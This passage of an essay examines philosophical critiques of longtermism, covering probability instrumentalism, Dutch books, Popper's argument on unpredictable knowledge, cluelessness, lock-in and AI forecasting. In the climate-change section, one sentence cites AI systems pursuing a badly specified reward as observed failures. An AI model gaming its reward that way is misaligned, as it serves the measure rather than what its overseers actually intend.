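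If Wilkinson is right, anyone who adds up value impartially across time and ranks options by expected value alone can never call one real action better than another. Wilkinson finds this absurd and looks for an extension of expected value theory that can rank such options. Many existing proposals fail, but a stronger one may succeed. So Masrani's conclusion has more support than in 2021, though for a different reason. It is a problem for every impartial calculation, including near-term ones.

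Masrani's own solution is instrumentalism about probability, the view that probabilities are modelling tools to use where they help, and that not every belief needs one. He gives a die a 1/6 chance of landing on 4 because that is useful, but he might choose another number if the die fell into sand instead of onto a table. Assigning probabilities to party guests is useful too. Nobody has to assign one to the Pasadena game, so the game cannot interfere with a choice about dinner.

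A longtermist could equally say that it is useful to ignore Pasadena games and assume some measure over futures. Masrani calls this "a perfectly legitimate response", but asks the longtermist to defend the assumption with data, or with a physical theory of the kind that justifies probabilities for gases. He thinks Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge rules out such a theory of human society.

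The dispute is no longer about infinity, and Masrani has returned to his complaint about guessed numbers. Daniel had anticipated this in December. He thought the best argument against longtermism in this area would point to some practical difference between forecasting a party and forecasting the far future, such as the complexity of the question or how little people agree about the answer. Masrani's standard is also less damaging to longtermism than he implies. Astronomers have both data and theory on asteroid impacts, so an instrumentalist can assign a probability to one. But the instrumentalist cannot use astronomy to work out how many more people would have lived if the asteroid had missed.

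### Dutch books and the credence assumption

Thornley had argued that anyone who refuses to assign probabilities, even to a claim such as "at least 10¹⁶ people will exist in the future", is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The two 60p tickets, one on rain and one on no rain, are an example.

Thornley also said that such a person is "accuracy-dominated", meaning that some other set of credences is closer to the truth however things turn out. For example, someone might have a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If we measure inaccuracy by adding the squares of the errors, theirs is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate, with a total of 0.50 either way.

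Masrani's answer came in March, in *The Credence Assumption* (2021). He maintains that all such arguments rest on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which says that any measure of belief that meets certain conditions must follow the laws of probability, apart from a possible change of scale. In the version he quotes, there are three conditions:

- Each belief has a strength that is a single real number.
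- The strength of belief in "not P" depends only on the strength of belief in P.
- The strength of belief in "P and Q" depends only on belief in Q and on belief in P given Q.

Masrani calls the condition about single numbers the credence assumption. It implies that, given any two claims, a person must find one more plausible or both equally plausible, even if one is about tomorrow's weather and the other about the year one million. No law of nature requires this, and Masrani chooses not to assume it. He holds that without it, Dutch books and accuracy arguments "disappear".

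He is wrong about where Dutch books come from. Frank Ramsey set out the argument in 1926, two decades before Cox's theorem, and it doesn't depend on that theorem. As Hájek explains in *Dutch Book Arguments*, it treats a person's credence in a claim as the price at which they would buy or sell a bet on it. If the prices break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can combine bets at those prices so that the person is sure to lose money. The argument concludes that anyone open to such a loss is irrational.

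But the argument does depend on a very similar assumption, that the most a person would pay for a bet is also the least they would sell it for. Suppose someone would pay at most 1p for a ticket that pays £1 if at least 10²⁴ people live in the future, and would sell one for no less than 50p. For the opposite ticket, their buying and selling prices are 50p and 99p. A bookmaker who sells this person both tickets collects 51p and pays out £1. A bookmaker who buys both pays £1.49 and gets back £1. So the person is in no danger of a sure loss, even though they have no single credence.

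A commenter had already told Thornley that the Dutch book argument requires a willingness to take either side of a bet. Thornley had claimed that anyone whose credence in 10²⁴ future people is below one in a billion should be ready to bet against it, risking £1 billion to win £2. Most people would refuse, but they might also refuse to pay £2 for a ticket that wins £1 billion if those people come to exist. Refusing both bets doesn't commit them to any particular credence. Hájek adds that someone who sees a bookmaker coming can turn down every bet.

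Masrani is therefore right that these arguments do not require anyone to have a precise credence. They do still limit the prices people can sensibly offer. The person with two prices for each ticket would be certain to lose money if the two buying prices added up to more than £1. A wide gap between prices also leaves open what Shivani should do with her $10,000, because she cannot turn down every bet, and keeping the money is also a choice.

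### Deciding without credences

Masrani's alternative is still to create options and criticise them. He now compares this to evolution, with guesses corresponding to mutation and criticism to selection. He would ask how to design systems that withstand bad decisions, rather than how to make perfect ones.

He would not want a perfect rule even if someone found one. He imagines a flawless machine that whispers an order into its owner's ear every ten seconds. He objects that the owner would never have a reason to question it, because he sees the end of criticism as the heart of authoritarianism. This objection counts against people who treat a formula as infallible, but less against Cotton-Barratt, who said that expectations over future lives should not be a fundamental tool for making decisions and wanted to keep them as one aid to thinking about the future.

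A friend worried that without an explicit rule, Masrani could endorse whatever conclusion he liked. Masrani answered that criticism is not arbitrary, and that anyone who doubts this should tell their family they plan to take up drinking and driving. This is a good answer, but the family's criticism depends on a rough probability and a judgement of how bad the outcome would be. Most drunk drivers get home safely, and the family will object because the chance of killing someone is still too high.

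Masrani's argument is stronger against claims that have nothing to support them. On the Forum he invented a war over blueberries in the year 254,012,412 that causes infinite suffering. If his opponents can respond only by lowering their credence, he can always raise the amount of suffering. He would rather they called the story absurd and moved on, as he thinks any other community of researchers would. A commenter replied that most researchers look for interesting truths rather than make decisions, and that most communities of decision-makers badly neglect large-scale problems. Masrani's March essay got little response when he announced it on the Forum in *Re. Longtermism* (2021), where one reader suggested a clearer title.

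Economists have developed more formal alternatives for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. Freitas-Groff's *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism* discusses a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. Under this rule, people consider every set of probabilities they find plausible, work out each option's expected value under the set that is worst for it, and choose the option for which this value is highest. Someone who follows the rule and knows only that an urn contains red and yellow balls would pay nothing for a ticket that pays £1 if a red ball is drawn, and nothing for the same ticket on yellow, but would pay £1 for a ticket that wins on either colour.

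Freitas-Groff argues that a cautious rule like this need not favor malaria nets. The most pessimistic probabilities may be those on which the far future contains terrible suffering, and someone following the rule would then try to prevent that suffering. Freitas-Groff still prefers expected utility, partly because the alternatives can make people avoid useful information.

Under the cautious rule, Shivani should spend her $10,000 on the far future if the pessimistic probabilities imply that it would prevent even a little of that suffering for an enormous number of people. If they imply that it would make no difference there, she should buy the nets and save about three lives.

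## 2021 to 2026: does the growth of knowledge make the far future unpredictable?

Masrani thought longtermists could never justify their probabilities, because he believed Popper had proved that nobody can predict the course of history. If that is right, longtermists could not save the case for strong longtermism by improving their estimates.

### Popper's proof

Popper gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, the belief that social science can predict the course of history from its laws or trends, which he blamed for the crimes of fascism and communism. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* (2021), quotes its five steps:

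1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. There can therefore be no historical social science that corresponds to theoretical physics.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misconceived.

Popper said the argument rules out predictions of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge might influence them. An economist, he said, can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

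The second step is decisive, and Popper found it convincing in itself, since people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. In December 2020 Masrani illustrated it with someone living in 1200, who could not have assigned even a low credence to the internet being invented in the 1990s because they could not have had the thought. *More Against Longtermism* (Ball, 2022) quotes a 2022 essay in which Chugg uses a similar example of somebody in the year 1000 who tried to influence the present and would find our problems unrecognisable.

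Popper also gave a more formal proof in *The Open Universe*, and credited the technique to Alan Turing. A commenter on Masrani's first Forum post reconstructed it. Two identical machines, Tell and Told, start in the same state. Tell has to predict Told's state an hour later, including whatever Told has written by then, and Told has to do the same for a third machine. Since Tell and Told are identical and have equivalent tasks, they must finish at the same moment. But Tell's answer has to describe Told's answer as well as the rest of Told's state, so it is longer and must take longer to write. This is a contradiction, so no machine can always complete such a prediction in time.

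The commenter thought this argument established too little, because it concerns exact predictions of a machine's whole state and might not rule out predicting one aspect of the world. If it did rule out rough predictions too, the commenter could not see how anyone could predict anything, even that the sun will continue to exist.

### From certainty to odds

Another commenter objected that people can predict future knowledge probabilistically. Before tossing a coin, they can say there is a 50% chance that in a minute they will know it landed heads. Masrani replied that this predicts only that they will know something, not what they will know. He compared it to predicting that physicists will one day unify quantum mechanics and general relativity, which is much easier than describing the theory. The commenter answered that the odds do give some information about the content, because people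 would expect to know the result whether the chance of heads was 50% or 90%.

Masrani's distinction is good, but it helps his opponents. Someone who worries about engineered pandemics wants to know how likely somebody is to find a way to make a deadlier virus, and does not need to know the method.

People can also give a probability to a result they don't yet know. Suppose that 10 of the last 100 vaccines to reach a certain stage of testing worked. Nobody can know whether the next one works until the trial is over, but 10% is a sensible estimate. Popper's second step rules out a specific credence in a discovery that nobody can describe even roughly, such as the internet in 1200. For discoveries that people can describe, the difficulty is finding past cases that are similar enough, which is the old complaint about guessed numbers. The proof adds less to that complaint than Masrani thought.

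### Laws, trends and the climate

Max Daniel, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, guessed that everyone in the discussion, including Greaves and MacAskill, would agree that no social science is like theoretical physics. He asked why conditional predictions, which Popper allowed economists to make, would not be enough for longtermists.

Daniel's main example was climate change. How bad it will be in 2100 depends on batteries, carbon capture, geoengineering and how people adapt, all of which depend on future knowledge, but nobody concludes from this that governments should do nothing. A commenter who sympathised with Masrani answered that climate change is already happening and has been measured, whereas nobody had built or observed human-level AI. Daniel conceded that planning for the climate was better grounded, but thought the two problems "differ in degree but not in kind".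 He argued that nobody has observed six degrees of global warming either, and that researchers had already seen AI systems fail in relevant ways, for instance by pursuing a badly specified reward. He added that people could extrapolate the price of computing power just as they extrapolate emissions.

Masrani answered in 2021 that climate forecasts rest on laws and AI forecasts on trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Trends stop, so a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Daniel had cited *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* as warnings against planning around only the predictable parts of the future, but Masrani thinks they show what happens when people mistake a trend for a law.

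He is right about trends, but climate forecasts do not rest on physical laws alone. People can use physics to predict roughly what a given amount of carbon dioxide will do, but not how much of it they will emit. Masrani himself, drawing on Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* in his appendix, separates the basic greenhouse effect, which rests on well-understood physics, from detailed forecasts 80 or 100 years ahead, which he considers close to meaningless. In a 2008 survey that Silver cites, only 19% of climate scientists thought that computer models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead. If a forecast can depend on both laws and trends, Daniel's word "degree" is more accurate.

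Masrani also accuses Greaves and MacAskill of extrapolating without limit in their 2021 revision, which gives six scenarios for the number of future lives. These range from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. Each figure is a number of centuries multiplied by a number of lives per century. Masrani says this makes the same mistake six times. But the figures estimate how many lives there would be if civilisation lasted that long and grew that large, and they don't assume that a present trend will continue. The weak point is the probability assigned to each scenario.

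Masrani's comparison with Marxism has a similar problem. Popper described how, as a young man, he felt obliged to help bring about a communist society because he thought it was coming anyway. Masrani sees the same trap in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, where Ord wants humanity to secure its survival first and says "the rest can wait". This is a fair warning about neglecting present suffering. But Ord's reason for urgency is that humanity might not survive, and a donor who thought a good future was inevitable would have no reason to pay for it.

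### Complex cluelessness

Greaves has argued that uncertainty about the future is also a problem for people who fund malaria nets. The nets change the size of the population, which may affect economic growth, politics and the risk of war for centuries. Greaves expects these later effects to outweigh the ones GiveWell measures, but doesn't know whether they are good or bad. She calls this complex cluelessness. The response she finds most appealing is to look for actions whose long-run effects are easier to judge, such as reducing the risk of extinction.

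Masrani calls complex cluelessness "not being able to see into the future". The first of his two objections is that Greaves expects too much of evidence, which can eliminate theories that fail but can never guarantee what will work for ever. Greaves had mentioned a trial in which free sanitary products did not raise girls' school attendance. Masrani counts that as ordinary progress, because researchers discarded a mistaken theory. This is good Popperian advice on reading trials, but it doesn't answer Greaves's worry about effects that no trial measures. A donor still needs a reason to ignore those effects.

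Masrani also objects that Greaves's solution is circular, since she points to extinction risk partly because longtermists already fund it. But she also gives the familiar argument about the size of the future. Masrani's case is stronger on whether a particular grant reduces the risk at all. A commenter on his first post pointed out that AI safety work might backfire by speeding up AI development or making people complacent. A donor who is clueless about how bed nets will affect politics in 2100 may be just as clueless about whether an AI safety grant will backfire.

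### Extinction and lock-in

Longtermists do not have to foresee future discoveries if the outcome they want to prevent is permanent. For example, we can know that human extinction in 2080 would mean no human inventions in the year 3000 without knowing what people would otherwise have invented. With an attractor state, Shivani needs only a forecast for the next few decades and some reason to think that the result will last. Greaves accepts in *The Case for Longtermism* that effects become less certain further into the future, but still finds longtermism plausible.

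This is a convincing reply to Popper's argument in the case of extinction, because new knowledge can't help a species that no longer exists. But if humanity survives, new knowledge will affect how long it lasts and how well people live. Shivani can therefore know that extinction is permanent without knowing how much preventing it is worth.

The case for other attractor states is less secure. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools, and worries about "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes very hard to change. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* finds it contentious that society is malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history moves from an early flexible period to a later rigid one. Chugg and Masrani reviewed the book in *Longtermism Revisited* (2022), an episode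 of their podcast Increments, and discussed whether value lock-in is plausible and whether anyone can act on longtermism.

Popper's argument gives a reason to doubt lock-in, because an unforeseeable discovery might undo it. If a world government had a 1% chance of collapsing in each century, it would last 100 centuries on average, and its chance of surviving 1,000 centuries would be about one in 23,000. Shivani's calculation allowed for an effect that lasts until the end of civilisation, which might be 10 million centuries away.

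Yet at 10 billion people per century, 100 centuries under a bad government still means 10¹² lives. If the improvement that Shivani pays for lasted as long as the government did, her $10,000 would be worth 10¹² × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.00001, or 100 lives, exactly as in the draft. If the improvement had only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, her money would be worth 0.1 lives, and she should buy nets. Her choice therefore depends on how quickly people could undo what she had done. That is hard to estimate, but it does not require a prophecy about the next billion years.

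A follower of Popper also has a special reason to fear lock-in. A government that silenced its critics might prevent the discoveries that would bring it down, and Chugg's main concern is protecting people's ability to correct mistakes.

### Predictions with dates

In 2023, Masrani defended prediction against Brett Hall, another admirer of Popper, whose podcast TokCast explains the ideas of David Deutsch. Hall had said that all predictions involving people are prophecies. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani replied that people constantly make such predictions and often get them right. For example, he could predict that his landlord would be upset if he stopped paying rent. He also argued that predictions about people can't all be wrong, because if one is wrong, the opposite prediction is right.

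Masrani took two further examples from Javier Milei, an economist who had just won Argentina's presidential election. Milei had predicted that if the country lifted its currency controls without a strong boost to confidence, inflation would rise to 150% in a good case and about 450% in a bad one. Milei had also predicted an economic "singularity", in which technology would bring radical abundance, but gave no date. Masrani considers the inflation forecast legitimate because it concerns specific events under specific conditions at a specific time, so people can check it. He regards the singularity prediction as the kind of prophecy that Popper's proof excludes.

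This is hard to reconcile with his 2021 essay, which gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) That prediction has a date, which doesn't make it more likely to be true but does make it testable. Once someone specifies what would count as AGI, anyone still alive in 2071 can check it. Masrani could answer that it depends on discoveries in a way that next year's inflation does not, but then the date is not what separates science from prophecy.

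Whether people can forecast decades ahead is partly an empirical question. Masrani quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote in *Superforecasting* that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues published more favourable results. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about things that change slowly, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. So expertise can help over decades on some subjects. The study doesn't support forecasts over centuries, but the reply about extinction doesn't depend on them.

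AI is a harder test because it depends directly on new knowledge. In 2021, Masrani mocked longtermists for believing in a "Law of Inevitable Technological Progress" that put the language model GPT-3 one step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2. He was right that no law guaranteed further progress, but the trend continued, and by late 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People who had extrapolated from GPT-3 in 2021 had a better idea of what the next five years would bring than people who had dismissed the subject.

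Forecasters have changed their dates for advanced AI much more than the direction they predict. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasters at the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A Bayesian would say that they updated on new evidence, mainly an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. A Popperian can reply that anyone who relied on the earlier dates would have planned badly. Both are right, but the new forecast will soon face the kind of test that Masrani asked for in 2023.

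### Probabilities of doom

In a 2024 podcast debate, Liron Shapira, a software engineer who fears that AI will wipe out humanity, asked Chugg and Masrani how probable they thought this was. Chugg declined to give a number, saying that it would vary wildly from day to day and that he would not be willing to defend it or bet on it. Masrani said he objected on principle to putting numbers on his beliefs, and placed AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. He called the probability of human extinction within a century a "meaningless question".

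Chugg made an exception for asteroids, because astronomers have counted them and can model their paths. He also worried about nuclear war, but said that nobody has a good statistical model of geopolitics. This is instrumentalism about probability applied case by case, and it explains why he can fear both dangers but assign a probability only to asteroid impacts.

Shapira then asked whether humanity's next hundred years felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said solid, but agreed that he would not have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He was willing to say how strongly he believed something, and objected only to numbers, because they lead people to compare things they should not. Yet "solid" and "rickety" are already a comparison. If he can say that the danger was greater in 1962 than it is now, the question has some meaning, even if no one can answer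 it with a percentage. But a government could not use his answer to decide how much to spend on reducing the danger.

The two hosts were still arguing about AI in April 2026, when they recorded *AI, Evolution, and The God Test* (Wright, 2026), a conversation with the writer Robert Wright about his forthcoming book. They discussed whether AI is better seen as a tool or as a superintelligence, and whether evolution has a direction. Popper took up a version of the second question in *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he begins his discussion of laws and trends by asking whether there is a law of evolution.

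### Consequences nobody has thought of

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni has a doubt much like Masrani's but still uses credences. He has written on the Forum about unawareness, which means being unable to list all the possible consequences of an action, or being able to describe them only vaguely. The person in 1200 who could not think of the internet is an extreme case. DiGiovanni argues that people who care impartially about all consequences are in a similar position today, and that their credences should be imprecise, covering a range of values instead of a single one.

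If the range is wide enough, it can't be used to rank the options. Suppose Shivani thinks that, once she allows for effects she has not imagined, her grant to AI safety might be worth anything from 100,000 lives saved to 50,000 lives lost. She then has no basis for saying that it is better or worse than keeping the money, even if she obeys all the laws of probability.

DiGiovanni's argument avoids the step Masrani could not justify, from "nobody can foresee this discovery" to "probabilities are meaningless here". But it also applies to malaria nets, because nobody has imagined their distant effects either. To prefer the nets, Shivani would need a reason that does not depend on adding up all the consequences, such as Popper's view that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next.
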